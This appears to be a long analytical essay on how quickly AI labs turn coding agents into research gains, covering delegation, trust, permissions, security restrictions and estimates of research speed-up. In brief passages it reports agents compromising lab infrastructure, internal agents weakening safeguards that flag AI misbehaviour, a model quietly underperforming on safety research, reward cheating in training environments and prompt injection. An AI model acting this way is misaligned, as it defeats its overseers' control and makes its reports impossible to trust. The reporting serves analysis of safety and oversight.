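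Knowledge of the subject may matter more than time spent with the tool. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude rated how well each user understood the task. Novices achieved success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The ratings came from the same transcripts as the outcomes, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and researchers at a frontier lab would rarely count as novices in their own work.

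Microsoft's data suggest that engineers learn the basics of working with agents quickly. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed engineers who were using command-line agents in the second week of January 2026 and estimated that they merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. If these engineers had needed months of practice, their gains should have grown. But they had already had access to other AI coding tools for years, and counting pull requests would not show whether they were learning to take on harder work.

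### Better models and new habits

Better models should reduce the skill required, since they need less detailed instructions and less correction. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Success rates rose both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, but people in software jobs stayed about five points ahead when producing code.

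New models also make new ways of working possible, and people may be slow to adopt them. Some agents can now pursue a goal through repeated rounds of planning, acting and testing until they meet a stated condition. A user who is good at supervising single edits has to learn how to write a condition that the agent can't satisfy in some useless way. Habits formed with older tools can also make this harder. At Microsoft, engineers who had used Copilot, an AI assistant, in their code editors were more likely to try its command-line version, but had 12 to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it.

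In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, which made it possible to test whether people use a stronger model's extra ability. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5, to account for other changes over the same period. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (range −1.4 to +4.3).

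Hua also studied developers who switched models at ordinary upgrades. They did not merge significantly more pull requests per week after switching. There was also no sign that they gave the new model harder tasks, since they did not write longer descriptions or build new features more often. Hua's main explanation is that they were still giving the new model tasks that the old one could already do. If so, the unused ability is an adoption lag, and users have to learn to give new models harder tasks.

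The measure is weak, though. Developers merged about 95% of their pull requests even before upgrading, and nearly always approved their own work, so there was little room for improvement. A merge count also does not measure time saved. The upgrade comparison covers only one week before and one week after a release, which is hardly enough time to form new habits.

Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so 50 hours of practice takes two and a half weeks and 300 hours takes fifteen. But according to the release dates Hua lists, Anthropic released a new Opus model every six to nine weeks between April and September 2026, which gave the average user only 120 to 170 hours with each. Anyone who needs 300 hours to master an agent will have to change models at least once before then.

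## Building trust and checking AI work

Someone who has learned to instruct agents well still has to decide how much of the agents' work to check. Users learn how reliable a model is only by checking its work, and until then the checking can take as much time as the model saves. People therefore delegate less than a model could handle, especially when the model or the kind of task is new to them.

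### When delegating pays

Delegating a task is worthwhile when the time saved exceeds the checking time plus the expected time lost to missed errors. That expected loss is the chance that an error gets past the check, multiplied by the time the error would waste.

Suppose a researcher needs a script that compares two training runs. Writing it by hand would take two hours and describing it to an agent takes ten minutes, so delegating saves 110 minutes before any checking. The agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of such scripts. A 30-minute check catches four out of five of these mistakes, which leaves an unnoticed error in 2% of scripts. If each missed error wastes ten hours, missed errors waste an average of 12 minutes per script. Together, checking and missed errors take 42 minutes, so the researcher saves an average of 68 minutes per script, ignoring the time it takes to fix the mistakes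 the check catches.

Now suppose the researcher has never used this agent and fears that half its scripts are wrong. They read every line, which takes 90 minutes and catches nine out of ten mistakes. They still expect to miss an error in 5% of scripts, and to lose an average of 30 minutes per delegated script as a result. The total is now 120 minutes, more than the 110 saved by delegating, so they write the script themselves, and the lab gains nothing from the agent even though it is as capable as before.

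It takes a while to find out that the agent is better than feared. The 30-minute check stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 6% of scripts contain a serious mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the researcher would need about 59 clean checks in a row, which would take some 30 hours. Even an agent that got only 3% of scripts wrong would have about a one-in-four chance of passing them all at the first attempt. Colleagues can speed this up by pooling their results, although a good record on one kind of task is only weak evidence about another.

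### How trust grew at Anthropic

The staff Anthropic interviewed in August 2025 preferred to delegate work that was low-stakes or easy to check. They often described starting with simple tasks and handing over harder ones as they gained confidence. One engineer compared this to learning to rely on Google Maps, first for unknown routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. At first, the engineer had Claude write SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not Python, which they knew.

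An agent can save the most time on unfamiliar work, but users are also worst at spotting mistakes in such work. For that reason, some staff preferred to use Claude on things they knew well. A less experienced user might well have accepted a proposal from Claude that a security engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest.

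In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The delegation figure is rather imprecise because the survey offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so people who could delegate nothing had to choose the same answer as people who could delegate a fifth of their work. Some may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others to mean light checking. But the answers weren't anonymous, so staff would tend to be more favorable to their employer's product, which makes such a low figure fairly credible.

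People stepped in less in logs from the same period. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025, using 200,000 transcripts in all. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. The number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the estimated difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Models also improved over those six months, so we can't tell from the logs how much of the change came from trust.

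Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, found that the longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with improvements to the product. But these figures describe about one stretch in a thousand. The median stretch lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed.

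By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Some users may simply have been changing the settings to match their preferences.

Requiring fewer approvals does not necessarily make supervision worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Willison also doubts that constant prompts make people behave safely. People may catch more problems with less effort by watching an agent and interrupting it when something looks wrong, as experienced users do more often.

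However, people supervised harder work less. Among customers who connected their own software to Claude, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Some customers may also have reviewed the finished work in ways that Anthropic couldn't see.

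Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a "deployment overhang" that is much the same as an adoption lag. It compared METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with the longest stretches of work in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR measured how long a person would need, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. METR's figure also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most people to skip checking. An overhang seems likely, but its size is unclear.

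Anthropic staff have since handed much more work to Claude. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is a looser standard than full delegation. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

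Customers also seem to believe they could delegate a good deal. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes a survey of about 9,700 people in which about half thought AI could handle at least 30% of their work, a weaker claim than the title makes. They may not delegate that much in practice.

### Success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI's November 2026 report gives the most detailed published figures on what happens after researchers delegate a task. As summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

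| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even at these rates, delegation can save time. If a three-hour task succeeds 46% of the time, delegating it saves time on average as long as instructing the agent and checking the result take less than about 83 minutes. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the limit is 126 minutes. Long tasks can be worth delegating even though they fail more often, because each success saves more time. But researchers don't know in advance which attempts will succeed, so they have to check all of them, and any errors they miss lower both limits.

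People also had to help with many of the successes. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. To step in, a researcher must monitor the agent and understand the task well enough to correct it, which makes it harder to do other work in the meantime.

For that report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each session's outcome and group tasks by how long they would probably take a person. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It changed its method for the November comparison, so the two sets of results shouldn't be combined.

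Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes agents look better, since vague tasks are harder both to complete and to judge. If a quarter of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded half as often on those, a measured success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 40%. These tasks also take researchers the most effort to check.

The trend has a different problem, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of tidy tasks and 10% of messy ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are tidy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers choose more carefully and raise that share to 72%, the success rate doubles to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

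The bias could also run the other way. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the models' improvement. OpenAI's September report found that delegation was shifting towards longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of this effect, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can still differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Running the March and October models on the same tasks would separate the effect of better models from that of better delegation. Both help the lab, but only better delegation is evidence that an adoption lag was shrinking.

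Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a 76% success rate on staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. Users don't correct mistakes they overlook, so some sessions counted as successes may contain errors that nobody noticed.

### Code review as a bottleneck

As agents produce more, checking takes up a larger share of people's time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to review them. Traditionally, a second engineer reads each change before it joins the shared code. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing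 would need eight hours to read eight times as much code at the same speed.

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. As early as August 2025, one employee estimated that their job had shifted by at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code. Unlike a chip shortage, this bottleneck lasts only as long as the company wants a person to read the changes.

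Claude now reviews every proposed code change at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it found about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Engineers had missed those bugs, so catching even a third is useful. In the comparison script example, an automatic check that caught a third of mistakes would cut the error rate from 10% to 6.7%, close to the level at which the researcher could stop checking.

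But two thirds of the bugs would still have got through, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which take up engineers' time. The test also used code that Anthropic credits to its engineers. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code it wrote, since it could misunderstand the same thing twice. Merging code that no person has read may also make it harder to maintain.

Mathematics has had a similar problem. OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI revised fourteen of the manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI had also published formal, computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. Few questions in AI research can be settled this way. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that an experiment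 was worth running or that the researcher has drawn the right conclusion from it.

### When caution is worth the time

People waste time when they keep checking out of habit after a model has improved. Suppose the agent in the example now makes serious mistakes in only 3% of scripts. A 30-minute check then prevents about 14 minutes of expected loss, so it wastes about 16 minutes on average. If a missed error would ruin a training run and waste 100 hours instead of ten, the same check prevents about 144 minutes of expected loss and is well worth doing.

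How much checking AI work needs also depends on whether a mistake would be noticed without it. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. It could reproduce the crash and confirm that the fix worked, so there was little reason to review every step. A slightly faulty evaluation is more dangerous because it doesn't crash anything, and researchers may rely on its results for months.

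People can also check too little. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that workers used 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor revisions, and made heavier revisions to another 27%. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality. Someone who trusts an agent too much will also leave its work unedited.

Agents that can do damage beyond their task call for more caution. Willison worries about agents deleting the wrong files, and even more about attackers hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. Agents' access rights therefore matter as much as checks on their finished work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened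 safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Checking a sample of an agent's past work is less reassuring if its effort depends on the subject. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

People also need to keep the skills to check AI work. Staff at Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision," in which using Claude well requires coding skills that may fade as people use Claude more. To stay in practice, some occasionally solve problems by hand even when they know Claude could do it.

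## Tools, permissions and security work

A researcher may know how to use an agent and trust its work, but still get little from it because it doesn't have access to the code, data or chips. Other people usually control that access, so the researcher can't get it sooner by practising with the agent.

### What an agent needs

Take the researcher who wants an agent to test a new data filter, from writing the code to reading the results. The agent needs seven things. Labs divide up the work of providing them differently, but it might look like this:

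| Requirement | Who has to do what | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Code access | The teams that own the code decide what the agent may read and change | The filter may depend on code from several teams with different rules |
| A safe place to run code | Infrastructure engineers build a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from spreading | It has to resemble the real cluster without connecting to everything the cluster does |
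| Credentials | Security staff issue keys that open only what the task requires | Existing keys often belong to people and open far more |
| The right to launch training jobs | Cluster managers set limits on the size and number of runs | One faulty loop could fill the cluster, so automatic stops have to come first |
| A compute budget | Research leads take chips from other projects | Every project wants more chips |
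| Logs | Engineers put records of runs and errors where an agent can search them | The records may sit in tools built for people, next to sensitive data |
| The team's unwritten knowledge | Researchers write it down | They often don't notice what is missing until the agent gets something wrong |

Permission to change code doesn't help much if the systems that handle the changes can't keep up. As the number of code changes merged per day at Anthropic grew more than tenfold, source control, the system that stores code and combines everyone's changes, became the company's biggest development bottleneck. Anthropic took five months to move to a system of its own.

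Decisions about allocating chips can also be slow. In 2024, OpenAI reassessed its compute allocations every quarter, according to Fortune (2024), so a project that had just missed a round might have waited up to three months for a larger share. That wait is part of the adoption lag, unlike a shortage of chips, which is a bottleneck.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs keep a list of what AI systems may do, such as changing production code, starting training runs or opening sensitive data, and what human approval each action requires. A lab that uses agents has already had to make most of these decisions, so compiling the list should be fairly easy. But the list could be misleading if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Agents may also have access that nobody meant to give them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's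 August 2026 risk report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### The cold-start problem

Unwritten knowledge is the hardest item in the table to give an agent, because no administrator can grant it. An agent that starts without it has the cold-start problem, which one Anthropic employee called "probably the biggest blocker right now" in August 2025. Another said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial.

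A new colleague also needs things explained, but remembers the explanations. An agent often starts its next session without that memory, so someone has to explain again or write it down. If a written guide takes four hours to produce and saves 20 minutes of explanation per task, it saves as much time as it took to write after 12 tasks. A team of ten could reach that in two days, but a researcher who writes the guide and uses it alone once a week would need 12 weeks. People may put off writing guides that would clearly benefit the team, because most of the benefit goes to their colleagues.

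Such a guide usually goes in an instruction file that the agent reads when it starts work. OpenAI puts the rules for a code repository in a file called AGENTS.md and describes recurring jobs in "skills", which are small packages of instructions that can include scripts and reference documents.

The fullest account of how a team did this is Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026). In August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started building an internal software product without writing any code by hand. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to an "underspecified" environment rather than a lack of ability in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex didn't have the tools or structure to work towards a high-level goal. When it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it.

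They first tried one large instruction file. It left less room for the task, buried the important rules among unimportant ones, and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that pointed to design documents, plans and other records stored alongside the code. Automatic checks looked for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searched for documents that no longer matched the code. They also had to record decisions from chat threads in these files, because Codex could use only what was in the repository.

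An agent can't tell from written background whether its work is correct, so the team let Codex start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it, and read its logs and performance figures. Codex could then test whether it had met an instruction such as "make the service start in under 800 milliseconds" and keep working if it hadn't. The engineers also wrote automatic rules for the structure of the code and put instructions for fixing each violation in the error messages. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often overnight.

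After five months, Codex could take a new feature from one prompt to a finished change. Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The models also improved over those months, so better tools and documents were not the only cause of the gains. The team had also started with an empty repository and could record each decision as it was made, whereas a lab with years of old training code has to reconstruct decisions made by people who may have left. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without similar investment.

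Connectors, which let an agent search a company's chats and documents directly, make some of this writing unnecessary. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report left out or misrepresented anything. The model's review took 24 minutes and criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", which it could hardly have judged from the draft alone. However, connectors don't capture what people never typed, and they give agents access to a great deal of confidential material.

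Agents that can read the right logs can also reduce other people's waiting. Several teams at OpenAI that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and the questions apparently did not move to another channel run by people. Staff attribute these declines to coding agents, which they find very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. The support teams can spend the time saved improving their systems.

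### OpenAI's restrictions in summer 2026

The effect of access is usually hard to isolate because labs give agents new permissions when they adopt new models. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, permissions suddenly tightened while staff and models stayed much the same. The change is a rough natural experiment, meaning that one condition changed without researchers planning it.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used for training. Containers are isolated spaces for running programs, and models use them to try out code during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. OpenAI restored the service with significant extra restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reconfigured their workflows.

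*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. The company required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, separated riskier work from the internet, removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (access that is always on). It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

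Only part of the fall was an integration cost. OpenAI also chose to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute used for Astra, its strongest new model class, went to runs meant to test the new safeguards. Measured compute use may therefore have recovered before ordinary research did.

On August 7, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI added a second restriction that required Astra to run in higher-security environments. In the following week, GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

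Those three percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the GPUs in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. July's restrictions had affected a service many projects shared, so there was less unaffected work to switch to. In August, researchers could give the GPUs to models the new rule didn't cover.

OpenAI's figures show that a lab can find another use for most of its chips within a week, but not that the Astra teams adapted that quickly or that the replacement work was equally valuable. If an hour of GPU time on another model was worth half as much to OpenAI as an hour on Astra, the switch made up for only a little over 40% of the loss. GPU allocation also doesn't measure the time people spent changing their code.

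Moving the Astra work took longer. On August 18, eleven days after the rule, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company resumed its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, 39 days after the container shutdown. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. The 39 days may not all have been engineering time, because OpenAI also wanted more evidence about the model's behaviour before resuming the run. But the delay suggests that a frontier lab needs weeks rather than days to rebuild major workflows under new security rules, even when the work is urgent.

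The episode mostly concerns access for models in training rather than for the coding agents that researchers use every day. The two kinds of access share some infrastructure and many controls, so the delays are relevant to both, but a researcher who only needs an agent to edit code may get access back much sooner.

### How much access to give

Broader permissions let people benefit from agents sooner. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine and made developers more productive. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but the broader access had increased the damage a failure could do.

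Suppose that letting an agent launch runs without approval saves a team 50 hours a month, and that the chance of a serious accident is one in 1,000 each month, regardless of what the agent can reach. If it can reach only the team's own runs, an accident might waste 2,000 hours of work, an expected loss of two hours a month. If it can reach the whole cluster and an accident would waste 100,000 hours, the expected loss is 100 hours a month, twice what the team saves.

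Such a calculation leaves out harm to people outside the lab, which is one reason to accept slower integration. The team that saves 50 hours may not be the one harmed by an accident, and some of the systems that agents attacked in the summer's incidents belonged to other organisations. Labs also learn about some dangers only after granting access. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the labs' pauses a good first step but wanted them to use the time for "serious preventative controls". OpenAI's August figures make this kind of caution look less disruptive, at least when restrictions apply to one model and the chips have other uses.

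Slower integration helps only if it leads to better protection. Making an agent ask before every action is slow, and the protection weakens as users tire of reviewing requests. Claude Code users approved about 93% of its requests. A sandbox that limited what the agent could reach cut requests by 84%. If the limits are tight enough, an agent can run unattended. Narrower permissions can have a similar effect, since a lab can give many more agents access to a database if that access is read-only.

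Labs can therefore save time later by building standard secure environments early. Suppose security staff need three person-weeks to review each workload, while a standard environment takes 40 person-weeks to build and another half a person-week to move each workload into it. The standard environment saves staff time after 16 workloads, and with 50 it takes 65 person-weeks instead of 150. Shared components may also be safer. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software had held up well, and that the parts Anthropic had built itself were often the weakest.

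Anthropic did much of its security work before the July incidents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new product features. It blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this work, it took about 300 to 450 engineer-months.

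In April, Anthropic also froze changes for about a month to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules used in training. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and rewards that models could earn by cheating. So some of the time went into improving training as well as security.

The early work didn't prevent a second delay at Anthropic. The company had given too little attention to evaluations run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened, and it then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated monitoring system.

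Environments also need compute and upkeep after they are built. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitored, though the share varied widely. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead means a lab can run about 17% fewer agents. Standard environments still look like the better choice for a lab with dozens of similar workloads, but the lab has to keep running the monitoring and strengthen the environments when a more capable model arrives.

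## Reorganising research when code becomes cheap

Once agents have the access they need, writing code can become one of the quickest parts of a research project. But researchers still have to choose a question, wait for experiments, interpret the results and agree with colleagues on what to do next, and these tasks don't speed up to match. They take up a growing share of researchers' time, so the lab's gain increasingly depends on whether it changes how this work is done.

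### The half-the-work limit

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, five for coding and five for everything else. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes about 5.6 days, so the researcher finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast. Coding then takes up 11% of the researcher's time instead of half.

Further improvements in coding hardly help. An agent that made coding 80 times as fast would only cut the project from 5.6 days to just under 5.1. Even if code were free, the other five days would remain, so output could at most double. If coding is a share β of the work and nothing else changes, the limit is:

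maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − β)

If coding took no time, research would speed up by about 1.4x where coding is 30% of the work and 3.3x where it is 70%. The same limit, known as Amdahl's law, applied to Anthropic's code review queues.

The limit assumes that every project still needs the same amount of non-coding work, but a lab can reduce that amount. If two of the five non-coding days are spent waiting for help with broken experiments, and an agent can help immediately, the limit rises from 2x to 3.3x. Researchers can also save thinking time by having agents write more code. Two colleagues who would have spent a day arguing over four designs can have agents build all four and compare the results, if there are enough chips to test them.

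In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more radical reorganisation, in which agents ran a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

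People mainly chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But few research questions come with a score that agents can use to check their own progress, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Most projects will need more human involvement than this one did.

### What Anthropic's code figures measure

Code has become much easier to produce at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged for production use in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

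Claude's share of the code is a poor guide to speed, because an engineer could have Claude write all of it and still take just as long. The eightfold rise in code per person is more useful, but Anthropic gives two baselines for it. In the introduction to its report, Anthropic compares current output with 2021 to 2025. In the main text, it uses 2024 as the baseline and adds that output per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024.

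The 2024 baseline is probably the right one, since output was already climbing in 2025 and had reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter. The choice of baseline makes little difference, though. If output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the old level, an eightfold rise over the 2021 to 2025 average would be an 8.8-fold rise over 2024.

The average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If people who rarely code had dropped out of that group, the average would have risen without anyone writing more code. Kwa thinks a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

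### Kwa's estimate of research output

In July 2026, Kwa used the 8x figure to estimate how much more research each Anthropic researcher was producing thanks to coding agents. The estimate is a serial labour acceleration, and it assumes that AI doesn't speed up any work other than coding. Kwa takes 2021 to 2024 as the baseline and starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

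research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This exceeds the twofold limit on speeding up only half the work because the formula assumes extra code can make up for some of the other work, as when the colleagues build four designs instead of arguing.

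The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code can make up for other work. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, and at high values the two are almost interchangeable. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes σ = 1. For other values, Kwa uses two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is the increase in research output, M is the increase in code, and g is how many times as much code a researcher produces per hour of coding. Both equations assume that researchers divide their time to maximise research output. With M = 8 and β = 1/2, each value of σ determines g and U. The last column of the table applies the first equation to the case where coding takes no time.

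| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8x code | Share of time spent coding | Research output | Limit if code were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 2.7x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 4x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x | 10x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | none |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | none |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | none |

The last column shows how much reorganisation could matter. The limit is 2x at σ = 0 and 4x at σ = 0.5. A lab that keeps its old project plans and meetings probably has a low σ at first, and raises it as people find ways to replace discussion and guesswork with tests.

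If code output is fixed at 8x, however, research output hardly changes with σ, staying between 2.75x and 2.91x. When σ is 0.5, extra code is of limited use, so researchers move most of their time to other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if agents had made coding 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time. When σ is 2, code is such a good substitute for other work that researchers spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of 4.8x is enough. The larger speed-up when σ is low roughly offsets the lower value of the extra code.

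The two effects cancel so closely only because the 8-fold rise in code output is close to e² (about 7.4), where a small change in σ around 1 does not change the answer. If code output had risen 20-fold, the same equations would give 3.4x at σ = 0.5 and 6.0x at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less precise if code output keeps growing.

The share of time spent coding before AI matters much more. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives 1.87x if that share was 30% and 4.3x if it was 70%. Output more than doubles only if the share was above a third. Kwa is quite uncertain about the share and thinks a fuller analysis should vary it.

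If code couldn't substitute for other work at all, researchers who used their time well would at most double their code output, because they would have no use for more. Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise in code that it must be a reasonable substitute. But someone who accepts the half-the-work limit could conclude instead that much of the new code does little for research.

### Code that is worth less

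Kwa made two corrections for the possibility that new lines of code are worth less than old ones. The first splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the AI speed-up on high-stakes work is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes work. If researchers used to spend half their coding time on each, an eightfold rise in total code would imply speed-ups of about 23x for low-stakes code and 2.8x for high-stakes code. Research output would then rise by 2.49x. The result ranges from 2.33x, if 90% of coding time used to be low-stakes, to 2.66x, if 30% was.

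The second correction allows for AI writing more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without permission to use AI. Their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a "sketchy central estimate", which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4x. With both corrections, research output rises by a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08.

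Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. However, engineers who no longer have time to read their code are less likely to notice bloat.

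There are also reasons to expect a higher figure. If AI made the other half of the work even 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and thinks the true figure was probably above 2x.

Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, found 2x plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. By the Cobb-Douglas formula, that would raise research output by only about 1.6x.

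Rush's caution seems right for the mid-2026 data, since fairly ordinary assumptions can give answers above or below 2x. Later evidence supports a higher number. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's overall progress implies a labour acceleration of about 3.7x under Greenblatt's conversion, although the models had also improved by then.

### Extra work of little value

When code takes little effort to write, people are more likely to do things they would once have skipped. Kwa's examples from METR include charting how a project's tasks depend on one another, building a web page for following long agent runs, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check.

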